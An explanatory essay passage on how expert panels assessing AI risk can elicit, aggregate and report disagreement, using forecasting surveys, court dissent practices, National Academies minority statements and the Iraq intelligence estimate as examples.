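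The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

So far, past accuracy doesn't show which camp to believe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found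 almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Once the reasons are written down, someone has to sort them. Most disagreements concern facts, methods, values or the meaning of terms. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about arguments over AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly divides premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones.

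Differences over terms are worth finding early because they are the easiest to fix. In its account of the panel's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two ways. In the main text, AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In a footnote, it has to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, with no limit on cost. Two experts who expect the same progress in AI could therefore give different dates for AGI, such as 2040 and 2055, because they are using different definitions. An assessment team should choose one definition, print it and ask the experts again, then report a disagreement only if the gap remains.

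A dispute is about facts if an observation could settle it. In the same wave, the median expert expected the longest task horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Two experts arguing in April over whether the horizon would pass three hours that year would have had their answer in May. For such disputes, the authors should give both expectations, then say which measurement would decide between them and who is likely to make it.

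New evidence may not narrow a disagreement about method. The sceptics in the 2023 project doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps were much use for predicting the future, and they started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. An assessment should give the result each method produces and report how well the method has done in any tests. On the tournament's 38 questions, for example, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend.

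Experts can also disagree because they hold different values. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up of the panel's tenth wave, covers benefits. Two experts can accept the whole forecast, including a ten-year jump in life expectancy, and still disagree about whether a government should hurry towards that future. An assessment should state the forecast they share and leave the choice to those responsible for making it. It should not average the experts' enthusiasm, because that would present a political choice as a measurement.

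Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. The quarrel over the UN panel's brief on OpenAI's agents is partly about terms (whether "misalignment" is the right word) and partly about method (how much a story about future catastrophe should count). A facilitator who separates the parts will often find that only one needs a paragraph.

### 20%, 8% and the numbers in between

The question about effective compute found its way into the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues write that AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years of progress could be compressed into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. An editor short of space might want one number. The plain mean is

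(0.20 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.14, or 14%.

Another common method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 and 8% becomes 0.08 / 0.92 ≈ 0.087. For two estimates we multiply the odds and take the square root (for *n* estimates, the *n*th root), then turn the result back into a probability:

√(0.25 × 0.087) ≈ 0.147, and 0.147 / 1.147 ≈ 0.128, or 12.8%.

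The two formulas give similar results here because the estimates are fairly close, but they can differ widely. For the final medians in the 2023 project, 20% and 0.12%, the plain mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.7%. The plain mean stays near half of the larger estimate however small the other one gets, while the geometric mean of odds changes considerably depending on whether a sceptic said one in a hundred or one in a thousand. In this example, the choice of formula changes the answer by a factor of about six, usually without the reader noticing.

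On the tournament's resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, so someone who has to place a bet should probably use a pooled number. But a reader who sees only 14% or 12.8% can't tell that two groups answered differently, or why.

In the original study, METR also asked what the probability would be if AI first outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% and the experts' only from 20% to 20.5%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Most of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI will reach that milestone, which people can watch for.

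Bengio and colleagues include this condition, but they write only that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", which is the superforecasters' figure. A reader who applied it to both groups would conclude that the experts had become less worried.

Reporting a single number would also hide a much wider split over the consequences. The forecasters estimated the probability of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four events, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold acceleration.

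There were also only eight experts and ten superforecasters in this pilot study, and METR warns that some of the combined figures are fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Most of this fits into a few lines:

In a small pilot study published in August 2025, eight AI forecasting experts and ten generalist forecasters estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the generalists. Assuming that AI first outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The groups disagreed far more about how such an acceleration would affect society.

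Even one person's probability can hide uncertainty. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. A cautious person could put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, and someone asking how high it might be could say 4/6. The answers differ because neither person has seen the die. This is one reason to collect a lowest and a highest plausible value along with the best estimate.

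Medians can also mislead. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that, within three years, AI agents will maintain most government software without human review. Their answers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 60, 65, 70, 70 and 75%. The median is 32.5%, which is not close to any expert's estimate. An eleventh answer of 60% would raise the median to 60%, while an answer of 4% would lower it to 5%.

A minister told "about a third" might hire some engineers, which would make little sense to either half of the panel. It would be better to report that five members gave 5% or less, five gave 60% or more and nobody was in between. The writers would then need to find out why the two groups disagree. Perhaps half the panel counted automatic tests set up by a person as "human review", in which case a clearer question might bring the two groups' estimates together.

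### Who agreed to answer

Critics object, with good reason, that these panels are self-selected. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 2023 project recruited participants who were worried about AI through the effective altruism community and through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy. That was reasonable for a study of why two camps disagree, but it can't be used to estimate how many people belong to each.

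Self-selection therefore damages a claim about what most experts think much more than a list of their reasons, which can be useful even if the people who replied are unrepresentative. If a group invites 100 experts, 40 reply and 30 of those call an event likely, then 75% of the replies call it likely. Among all 100, the share could be anything from 30% to 90%, depending on what the other 60 think.

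The most direct remedy for an unrepresentative sample of experts is to draw names at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a list of recent conference authors, and to publish the response rate. Organisers can also ask people who decline the full survey one question, to see whether their views differ from those of respondents. Breaking down results by field and employer helps readers see whether any group is overrepresented.

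Reweighting can correct for too many academics or too few women, but not for a trait that nobody recorded, such as how much someone likes to think about the end of the world. The tournament's results so far offer little reason to think that giving more weight to people with good track records would improve assessments of long-term risks.

A larger panel reduces the role of chance, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since put questions about AI research to its monthly panel, as described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a larger panel can still be unrepresentative if the same sort of person keeps volunteering.

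An official writing group has an easier task, because it can require members, as a condition of joining, to answer every elicitation question, even if the answer is "no view". Its results then cover every member, and the authors should present them as the opinions of forty appointed people rather than those of the field.

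## What courts do with minority opinions, and what carries over

Even after a careful elicitation, some members of a panel will still reject a finding that most of their colleagues accept. Appellate courts, which review the decisions of lower courts, regularly face the same problem. In many of them, a judge who is outvoted may publish a signed separate opinion alongside the ruling. The practice is old enough for researchers to have measured how often judges do this, what burdens it places on them and how many later judges take notice.

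### From the vote to publication

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court meet alone after hearing a case. The Chief Justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, without interruption, according to the federal judiciary's guide *Supreme Court Procedures*. They then vote in the same order. An expert panel that wants independent answers shouldn't copy that order.

If the Chief Justice is in the majority, he picks the justice who will write the Court's opinion. Otherwise the most senior justice in the majority does. The most senior dissenter can ask a colleague to write the dissent, and any justice may also write a separate opinion.

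The vote is still provisional. EBSCO's *Writing of Supreme Court opinions* describes how the justice writing for the Court circulates a draft, and the others join it, ask for changes, decline to join or wait to read the other opinions. Dissenters meanwhile circulate their own drafts. Justice William Brennan went through ten printed drafts before the Court accepted one, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works*.

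A majority of justices must agree to everything in the Court's opinion, so in a five-to-four case an author who ignores an ally's objection risks losing the majority. The author also sees the dissent before publication and can answer it, or drop an argument it has weakened. The published ruling includes the Court's opinion, the dissents and the concurrences, and shows who wrote and who joined each one.

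Accounts differ on how often a dissent wins at this stage. Brennan called it "a common experience" for dissents to change votes, sometimes enough of them to become the majority. U.S. Courts describes that outcome as rare. The available counts fit the second account better. Epstein, Landes and Posner's *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* cites a study of the Court's 1969 to 1985 terms, which found that at least one justice switched sides between the first vote and publication in 36.6% of cases, but that most switchers moved towards the majority. Justice Byron White switched in 22.5% of the cases where he started in the minority, and in only 3.3% of those where he started in the majority.

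Some of those who switched had presumably changed their minds, and others may have decided that a dissent wasn't worth writing. Either way, the published vote shows less disagreement than there was at first. A panel can keep the earlier disagreement visible by publishing both rounds of its elicitation.

### Dissents and concurrences

A judge writes a dissent to disagree with the result of a case, and a concurrence to accept the result but give different or additional reasons. Both are common at the US Supreme Court. Epstein and colleagues found at least one dissent in 62% of its cases from the early 1950s to 2008, and at least one concurrence in about 40%.

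Dissents and concurrences would both have a place in a scientific report. In the invented example of the software repairs, the eight authors who doubt the finding for old, badly documented programs would write a dissent, because they want the report to reach a different conclusion. Another author might distrust the benchmark behind the finding but accept the finding because she has studied six months of repair records from a hospital. She would write a concurrence.

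Her concurrence matters even though she voted with the majority. If somebody later shows that the benchmark was faulty, the majority's argument fails but hers still stands. A reader who saw only the vote would not know that the finding had a second, independent source of support.

Agreement on a conclusion can also hide disagreement about the reasons. The US Supreme Court sometimes decides a case without a majority behind any single opinion, and lower courts then struggle to work out what rule to follow. Epstein and colleagues left 11 such cases out of their sample. When members of a panel support a finding for different reasons, the panel should say so and report which reasons conflict.

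### Four courts with different rules

Courts differ in how much disagreement among judges they let the public see. They also differ in how long judges serve and whether judges can be reappointed, which both matter for how openly disagreement is reported.

| Court | Judges' terms | Separate opinions | What readers learn about the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Usually for life | Yes, by custom | How each justice voted, in nearly all argued cases |
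| German Federal Constitutional Court | Twelve years, once only | Yes, by statute | Who wrote separately, and sometimes the count |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, once only | Yes, by treaty | The count on each point, and who wrote separately |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Six years, renewable | No | Nothing |

The US Constitution doesn't mention dissents, so American justices write them by long custom. Germany deliberately chose to allow separate opinions. According to Klatt's *Das Sondervotum beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2023), its judges have been able to publish them since December 1970, and three judges issued the first within weeks, in a wiretapping case.

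The German statute allows judges to write separately about the result or the reasons if they argued for their view during the deliberations. The court's rules of procedure also require them to tell their colleagues as soon as they reasonably can that they plan to do so, and to submit the text within three weeks after the decision is completed. Colleagues therefore hear the objection while they can still act on it, and a dissenter can't delay the ruling indefinitely.

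German judges rarely use their right to publish a separate opinion. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Annual Statistics 2018* count 167 decisions with a separate opinion among the 2,264 that its two Senates published in the official collection from 1971 to 2017, or about 7%. This figure includes opinions that disagree only with the court's reasoning, so the gap with the American 62% is wider than it looks.

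The US Supreme Court and the German Senates both see few easy cases. The Supreme Court picks 100 to 150 cases a year out of more than 7,000 requests, and picks hard ones. In 2018 the Senates decided 12 constitutional complaints, while panels of judges called chambers, which have to be unanimous, dealt with 5,427. The American rate of dissent is higher, but much of the gap probably comes from custom and from how long each court will keep looking for a text that every judge can sign, so a low rate of dissent doesn't show that a group's members think alike.

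Article 45 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles any judge of the European Court of Human Rights to deliver a separate opinion when a judgment is not fully unanimous. The court votes on each point separately, so readers can see exactly where the agreement stops. Seven judges might agree that a state held someone too long before trial, but split four to three on whether it also violated that person's privacy. The court's rules also permit a "bare statement of dissent", which protects the judge's conscience by recording the disagreement but is of little use to anyone else because it gives no reasons.

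The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes no dissents. Its deliberations are secret, and its judgments name the judges who took part but do not disclose how they voted or whether they were divided. In many cases, however, an Advocate General first publishes a reasoned opinion, which the judges can reject. Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the court's original statute, recalled in 1964 that the court's founders had accepted this post partly to compensate for the ban on dissents.

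An Advocate General's opinion shows that a serious lawyer could reach another conclusion, but not whether any of the judges did. The Advocate General also writes it before the judgment, so it can't address the court's reasoning. A scientific panel that refused to print dissents could similarly publish an outside expert's assessment next to its own, but readers still wouldn't know what the panel's members thought.

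### Named votes and reappointment

The length of judges' terms matters because a judge on an international court who publicly votes against a government may later need that government's support to be reappointed. International lawyers call this problem a judicial trilemma, in which a court can fully have at most two of the following.

- Independence: judges are free to decide on the facts and the law.
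- Accountability: governments can hold judges to account, mainly by refusing to reappoint them.
- Transparency: outsiders can identify how individual judges voted.

If governments can see a judge's votes and also decide on a second term, the judge has a reason to please them. The Luxembourg court has renewable terms and protects its judges by keeping their votes secret. Germany chose open votes and ended reappointment. In its own history, the Federal Constitutional Court lists the right to dissent and the single twelve-year term under the same date. It says the single term was meant to strengthen the judges' independence. The Strasbourg court combined named dissents with renewable terms until 2010, when its member states switched to single nine-year terms.

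Anonymity gives only limited protection in a small group. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body served four-year terms, renewable once. Any individual opinions in their reports were anonymous, but only three members heard each appeal, and their names were known. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, because it objected to rulings he had helped to make.

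The trilemma explains judges' incentives persuasively. But the evidence that judges respond to these incentives comes largely from interviews with judges, who have their own reasons for describing their courts in a particular way. It does not show that every judge with a renewable term bends to governments.

The same incentives can affect experts whom governments nominate or appoint. Only government nominees could print a disagreement in the International AI Safety Report, but they may be the contributors least free to disagree with a government, because their names are public and their governments chose them. Ciarán Seoighe's notes in the interim report may have been entirely his own, but readers can't tell whether a nominee's note gives a scientist's judgement or a ministry's position. Those deserve different treatment, and labelling each note would be enough to distinguish them.

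Any member of the UN panel who hopes for a second three-year term has to think about how a named dissent would look to the General Assembly, which appoints members. Germany's solution of publishing the names and ruling out reappointment would suit the panel best. But three years is a short time to learn the work, so a single term should probably be longer, with only some members leaving each year.

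If a panel published how many members dissented and why, but not their names, members could still be reappointed. But a panel of forty may have only two members who know much about computer chips, so readers could guess who wrote an anonymous dissent about chips. Limiting members to a single term doesn't remove every pressure either, because experts also depend on employers and on the agencies that fund their research, and they may want a government job later.

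### What a dissent costs its author

Epstein and colleagues, including Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, assume that judges weigh benefits against drawbacks like other people. Writing a dissent takes time that a judge could spend on something else. It also makes work for the majority, who may resent it and be less helpful in later cases. In return, the dissenter gets some chance of influencing the law, a better reputation and the satisfaction of having spoken. When the drawbacks are larger, a judge will go along with a ruling he or she thinks is wrong. Epstein and colleagues call this "dissent aversion".

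Their data fit this account. In a sample of 1,025 published decisions from the federal courts of appeals, where three judges normally hear a case, only 80, or about 8%, had a dissent. Majority opinions were almost 1,400 words longer when there was a dissent, after allowing for the type of case and other factors. Majorities evidently do some work to answer dissents, since at the Supreme Court a single dissent added about 1,000 words to the majority opinion if the opinion mentioned it, and had no clear effect if it didn't.

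Busy judges dissent less. Across the regional courts of appeals, a 10% larger caseload per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower. Having 10% more judges on a court was associated with a rate about 6.5% higher, presumably because judges on a big court sit with any one colleague less often and have less to lose by annoying them.

This should worry anyone running an expert panel, because most panel members have other jobs. While the UN panel was hurrying to finish its first report, a member who doubted one finding would have had to write up those doubts in their spare time, then face the same colleagues at the next meeting. Each Supreme Court justice has three or four law clerks to help with research and drafting. A panel's secretariat could offer dissenters the same kind of help it gives chapter authors.

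The size of a group also matters. Epstein and colleagues give a simple formula for it. Suppose that each of *n* judges independently favours one side with probability *p*, and let *d* be the willingness to dissent when the judges disagree. The probability of at least one dissent is then

*d* × [1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The part in brackets is the probability that the group is not unanimous. If *p* is 90% and everyone who disagrees speaks up (*d* = 1), 27% of cases will have a dissent with three judges and 61% with nine. For a panel of forty experts the figure is 98.5%, so the panel would almost never be unanimous even if nine in ten experts would accept a typical finding.

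If *d* fell to 10%, so that only a tenth of disagreements led to a dissent, a panel of forty would print a dissent on about 10% of its findings, although somebody disagreed with nearly all of them. The formula is crude, because it applies one value of *d* to the whole panel. If each objector decided separately, and one in ten spoke up, the figure would be about a third. Experts also read the same papers and talk to one another, so they disagree less often than independent ones would. But when forty people publish a long report without any dissents, the most likely explanation is that dissenting was difficult or unwelcome.

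### Whether people accept a divided ruling

The traditional case against publishing dissents is that they weaken the institution. Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, complained that a dissent "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority depends. Chief Justice Earl Warren seems to have thought something similar in 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. He worked hard for a unanimous decision, and Justice Stanley Reed, who had been inclined to dissent, gave way. Many southern states still resisted the ruling for years, and we can't know whether they would have resisted more if Reed had given them a dissent to quote.

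Experiments with members of the public have produced mixed results. In *Courting the Public* (2009), the political scientists James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott described court decisions to people and varied details such as the size of the majority. People were more willing to accept a unanimous decision, even if they disliked the outcome. In *Perceptions of a Polarized Court* (2018), Michael Salamone found less reason to worry about dissent. He argues that it can even help a court win support, because people on the losing side see that somebody argued their case.

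Governments may react differently from the public. In *The Dilemma of Dissent* (2020), Daniel Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen found that states were less likely to comply with the judgments of international human rights courts when the judges had split. This could be partly because judges split over harder cases, in which compliance is also more difficult. But a government that doesn't want to act will find a published dissent convenient, and the same would be true of a dissent in an AI report.

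Lower acceptance is bad for a court, since people have to obey its rulings whether or not they agree. A scientific report, though, should be trusted only as far as its evidence supports it. If eight specialists have good reasons to doubt a finding, a minister who reads those reasons should become less sure of it. Dissent does harm when one weak objection makes readers doubt a well-established finding, or when they extend their doubt about one finding to the rest of the report. Strasbourg's practice of voting point by point helps with the second problem, because it shows how much the judges still agree on.

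### Harlan, Brandeis and the dissents nobody remembers

Defenders of dissent usually mention *Plessy v. Ferguson*. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to one, a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He wrote that the Constitution was "color-blind" and predicted that the ruling would do as much harm as the Court's 1857 decision that black Americans could not be citizens. He was right about the harm, and 58 years later the Court rejected the ruling's reasoning for public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

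It is harder to show that Harlan's dissent brought this about. Warren's opinion in *Brown* doesn't cite it, and relies instead on what segregation did to children's education. Harlan also wasn't a reliable guide on race in general. His dissent contains a hostile passage about Chinese people, and three years later he wrote the opinion that let a Georgia county close its black high school while still supporting one for white pupils.

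*Olmstead v. United States* (1928) is a better example of a dissent whose reasoning lasted. Federal agents had tapped a Seattle bootlegger's telephones without entering his property. Five of the nine justices held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. In dissent, Louis Brandeis argued that the protection had to cover new means of intrusion as well as old ones. He expected that the government would one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without taking them out of the drawer. Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, and the Supreme Court abandoned the *Olmstead* rule in *Katz v. United States* in 1967.

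*Katz* also had a dissenter, Hugo Black, who maintained that the Fourth Amendment did not cover eavesdropping at all. The Court has not adopted his view, and people who tell the story of Brandeis rarely mention him. Famous dissents are therefore a biased sample, because they are famous for having later prevailed.

No good figure exists for the share of dissents that later become law, but we can estimate a rough ceiling. The Constitution Annotated, a reference work from the Library of Congress, lists fewer than 300 decisions that the Supreme Court has overruled in more than two centuries, and some of those were unanimous. Since the 1950s alone, the Court has decided several thousand cases with dissents. So even if every overruling had proved a dissenter right, only a few per cent of dissents could have won this way. The estimate leaves out dissents that a legislature took up, as Congress partly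 did with Brandeis's, and those that the Court adopted without overruling anything.

Judges rarely cite dissents in later cases. Epstein and colleagues looked at 206 Supreme Court cases from three terms that had exactly one dissenting opinion. The Court never later cited 175 (85%) of those dissents. On average, it cited the majority opinions in these cases 7.8 times and the dissents 0.24 times. In the courts of appeals, later judges in the same circuit never cited 72 of 80 dissents (90%).

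Citations are an imperfect measure of a dissent's influence, since lower courts have to follow the majority and have little reason to quote the losing side. The paper also points out a selection effect. A judge who can show that the majority has misread the facts or the law will often win the argument in private and have no need to dissent, so published dissents would tend to be the weaker ones. If so, the main benefit of a right to dissent is that majorities correct errors because they know a colleague could expose them, which a count of published dissents cannot measure.

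Dissents can also draw attention to particular cases. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 9% of the appeals in which a lower-court judge had dissented, and 1.7% of those in which the lower court had been unanimous. Epstein and colleagues' comparison doesn't control for other features of the cases, but they note that studies which did so point the same way. A report's editors could likewise check the contested findings first when new evidence arrives.

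### What an expert panel can borrow

The most useful court practice to copy is the exchange of drafts. If the eight authors in our example send their reasons round before publication, the other twenty-two can narrow the finding to well-documented programs, which may satisfy some or all of the eight. If the majority won't change the finding, they can at least explain why the objection doesn't persuade them, so that a minister can compare the two arguments. The interim Safety Report printed Seoighe's objections without a reply, so readers have to guess what the writers thought of them.

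The practice of naming dissenters also carries over, with the protections that government appointees need. Names let readers see whether an objection to a finding about old software comes from people who maintain old software. They also discourage exaggeration, because dissenters will have to defend their statements later. An objection should address a particular finding, as when a Strasbourg judge dissents on one article of the Convention, because readers can't check a general complaint such as "The report is too gloomy."

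Other features of courts exist because a court has to settle a dispute. Judges hearing a case must take a view, and those who are 55% sure vote the same way as those who are certain. An expert panel doesn't have to pick a winner, so it can give a range or say that it doesn't know, and members without the relevant knowledge can give no view. Forcing experts to choose between "agree" and "dissent" would discard the probabilities that a good elicitation collects.

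A ruling also binds people until a court or a legislature changes it. People make plans around it, which gives courts a reason to stand by old decisions even when they have come to doubt them. An AI panel should not stand by last year's finding for that reason.

Finally, unlike judges, who can make something the law by majority vote, scientists can't change what an AI agent is able to do by voting on it. If a panel votes twenty-two to eight that agents can repair a forty-year-old tax system, and the agents then fail when someone tests them on one, the eight were right, and the panel can correct its finding the same week.

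## Choosing and writing minority statements

Scientific committees have printed dissents, under various names, since long before anyone assessed AI. Here, a minority statement is a reasoned disagreement with a particular finding, printed in the report with the dissenters' names.

### The National Academies

The US National Academies advise the American government on science. They appoint committees of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts, who typically spend between six months and two years on a question from a government agency. In brochures collected in EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), the Academies tell new members to strive for consensus, "but not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions". They add that explaining a disagreement may be worth more in the long run than a unanimous conclusion too limited to help anyone. Most committees still end up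 unanimous.

The National Academies allow any committee member who disagrees with the consensus to issue a dissenting opinion. In 2016, their *Our Study Process* web page covered this right in one sentence of a paragraph about conflicts of interest, and set no rules for a dissent's length, evidence or placement. They also require all authors to approve the final draft before release. This seems to conflict with the right to dissent, but presumably a dissenter approves the report with the dissent attached.

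Dissenting can be unpleasant even for members who have the right to do it. In *Supplementary Statement*, his lone dissent from a report on environmental research, Lewis (1997) praised his chairman's patience but wrote of the "temptation and pressure to sign a report that misses the mark".

One of the best models for a minority statement is in the appendix to a 2002 National Academies report on American fuel economy rules. Most of the committee had concluded that the rules increased traffic deaths by encouraging smaller and lighter cars. Leonard Evans writes in *Does CAFE Kill?* that the majority estimated 1,300 to 2,600 deaths a year and that two of the 13 members dissented. They were David Greene of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Maryann Keller, whom the National Research Council lists as retired from priceline.com.

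Greene and Keller named the two chapters they disputed and gave a different finding. In their view, nobody could yet measure how fuel economy affects safety, and the effect might be slightly harmful, slightly beneficial or nil. They accepted that the people in the lighter car fare worse in a collision. In a head-on crash, the changes in the two cars' speeds are in inverse proportion to their masses:

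Δ*v*₁ / Δ*v*₂ = *m*₂ / *m*₁

When two cars collide, the risk of death rises with roughly the fourth power of the change in speed, so people in a car half as heavy as the other face about 2⁴ = 16 times the risk of those in the heavier car. But if every car becomes 10% lighter, both masses are multiplied by 0.9, the factor cancels out and the changes in speed stay the same. The danger of being in the lighter car therefore doesn't show that making all cars lighter would kill more people.

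They then applied the most thorough existing study of American crashes to a 10% cut in the weight of all cars and light trucks. It predicted 16 more deaths a year in collisions with other road users, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 830 more in single-vehicle crashes. They published the second figure even though it weakened their case, and explained that they distrusted it because heavier cars did no better than lighter ones in barrier crash tests. Readers who find that explanation weak have the evidence to side with the majority.

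Evans answered the argument, but also called Greene "an environmental zealot". Named dissenters should expect some of this.

### What happened to the dissents on Iraq

On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a classified joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, called a National Intelligence Estimate. Three days later the director of central intelligence published an unclassified paper with almost the same key judgements. Congress voted on the use of force the following week.

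The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented in the classified version because it did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing "an integrated and comprehensive approach to acquire nuclear weapons". The public paper reduced this to "Most analysts assess Iraq is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" and did not mention the bureau or its reasons.

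The word "most" left out even more when the public paper described some aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The tubes could have been used in centrifuges for enriching uranium or in ordinary rockets. The paper said that most specialists believed they were for centrifuges and some believed they were for conventional weapons. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's bureau thought they probably weren't. The drafters turned this tie into a majority by counting two more agencies, whose job was to collect communications and images, not to analyse all the evidence.

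The Air Force, which had primary responsibility for technical analysis of drones, doubted that Iraq was developing one mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons. The public paper omitted the footnote stating this doubt.

Officials gave the committee mundane reasons for some of this. The officer in charge had told the drafters to avoid "we", because nobody knew yet whose name would be on the paper. So the drafters cut "We judge that" from "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", which turned a judgement about biological weapons into a statement of fact. Officials left out the agencies' names because they feared that publishing a doubt would give Iraq a believable cover story.

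Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller were more critical in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). They found that the public paper also omitted a box stating the agencies' confidence in each judgement, and that some changes seemed designed to heighten the sense of threat. One addition suggested that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland. Officials could not explain who had added it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. In the same article, Senator Jay Rockefeller complains that the changes all "broke" towards a more dangerous scenario. He slightly overstates this, since Mathews and Miller list several alarming claims that the public paper omitted, including that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons.

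The estimate might have recorded another dissent if the agencies had taken several months to write it instead of about three weeks. One State Department analyst disagreed with the finding on drones but never joined the Air Force's footnote, and told the committee this was probably "an example of the speed of the process".

The State Department's bureau was right about the nuclear programme. Inspectors found after the invasion that Iraq had not restarted it. The finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was also wrong, but no agency dissented from it, and letting agencies dissent can't reveal an error they all share.

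Another State Department analyst remarked that many readers never get past the key judgements. The same is surely true of AI reports, which are shortened repeatedly. The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues puts a page of "Key developments" before the executive summary, which in turn comes before the chapters. A press release is shorter still. At each step, an editor short of space will want to replace "twenty-two of thirty" with "most".

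A panel can guard against this by putting a pointer to the minority statement in the same sentence as the finding, wherever that sentence appears. The dissenters should also approve the wording of the contested finding in every shorter version, including the press release. For the invented finding on software repairs, the summary might read:

> Of the 30 authors, 22 think AI agents can carry out routine software repairs without supervision. The other eight, who work on old and badly documented programs, think this is not true of such programs (statement 1).

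That takes about thirty words more than the original, and a minister with a forty-year-old tax system would know to turn to the statement.

### Deciding which statements to admit

Few panels have written down what a dissent must contain. *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*, written for a US government commission, is half a page long. It allows only voting members to write a dissent, and they must give their name and affiliation and explain in no more than one page why they voted against a specific recommendation. Members who share an objection may write a joint dissent within the same one-page limit.

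An AI panel could adapt these rules. It would admit a view as a minority statement if it meets four conditions:

- It contests a finding in the report and quotes the sentence.
- It offers evidence for a different finding, or identifies a particular flaw in the evidence for the original one.
- Its author took part in the assessment or has published relevant work.
- Its author declares any employer, funder or other interest with a stake in the finding.

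The third condition lets some outsiders write minority statements. This is useful when a report refers to "some experts" and none of them is on the panel, because one of them could then make the case directly. The panel would probably have to ask outsiders to combine their objections, since a popular controversy could otherwise attract enough statements to fill an appendix.

The majority shouldn't decide alone whether a minority statement qualifies, since it has an interest in the answer. The Academies already appoint one or two independent monitors to check how a committee has responded to its outside reviewers, and an AI panel could have similar monitors also decide whether minority statements qualify. The monitors should apply the Academies' standard for reviewers, who judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, "not whether they concur with the findings".

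Greene and Keller would pass because they disputed stated conclusions, showed their calculations and sat on the committee. But they would have had to add a line about their interests, since an affiliation doesn't tell readers who pays for someone's research. The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reports that the Academies have since decided to publish authors' conflicts of interest in the reports themselves, rather than only online as they previously did.

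The *Minority Statement* in the National Academies' 1992 report on misconduct in science begins with its main objection, that the report's "overall tone presents an unbalanced treatment of scientists and institutions". This may have been right, but the objection would fail because nobody could check it and no particular finding would change if it were true. Ciarán Seoighe's complaint about the tone of the interim Safety Report would fail for the same reason. The *Minority Statement* also objects that the category "other misconduct" blurred the line between misconduct and questionable practice. That objection could be included by itself, with evidence of cases that the definition would misclassify, because it identifies a definition that the majority could defend or rewrite.

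A monitor who turns down a complaint about tone should ask which sentences prompted the complaint. Often two or three sentences did, and the author can contest those.

One page is enough for most statements, but Greene and Keller's calculations would not have fit. A panel could print one page and publish the rest online.

### The case against printing dissent

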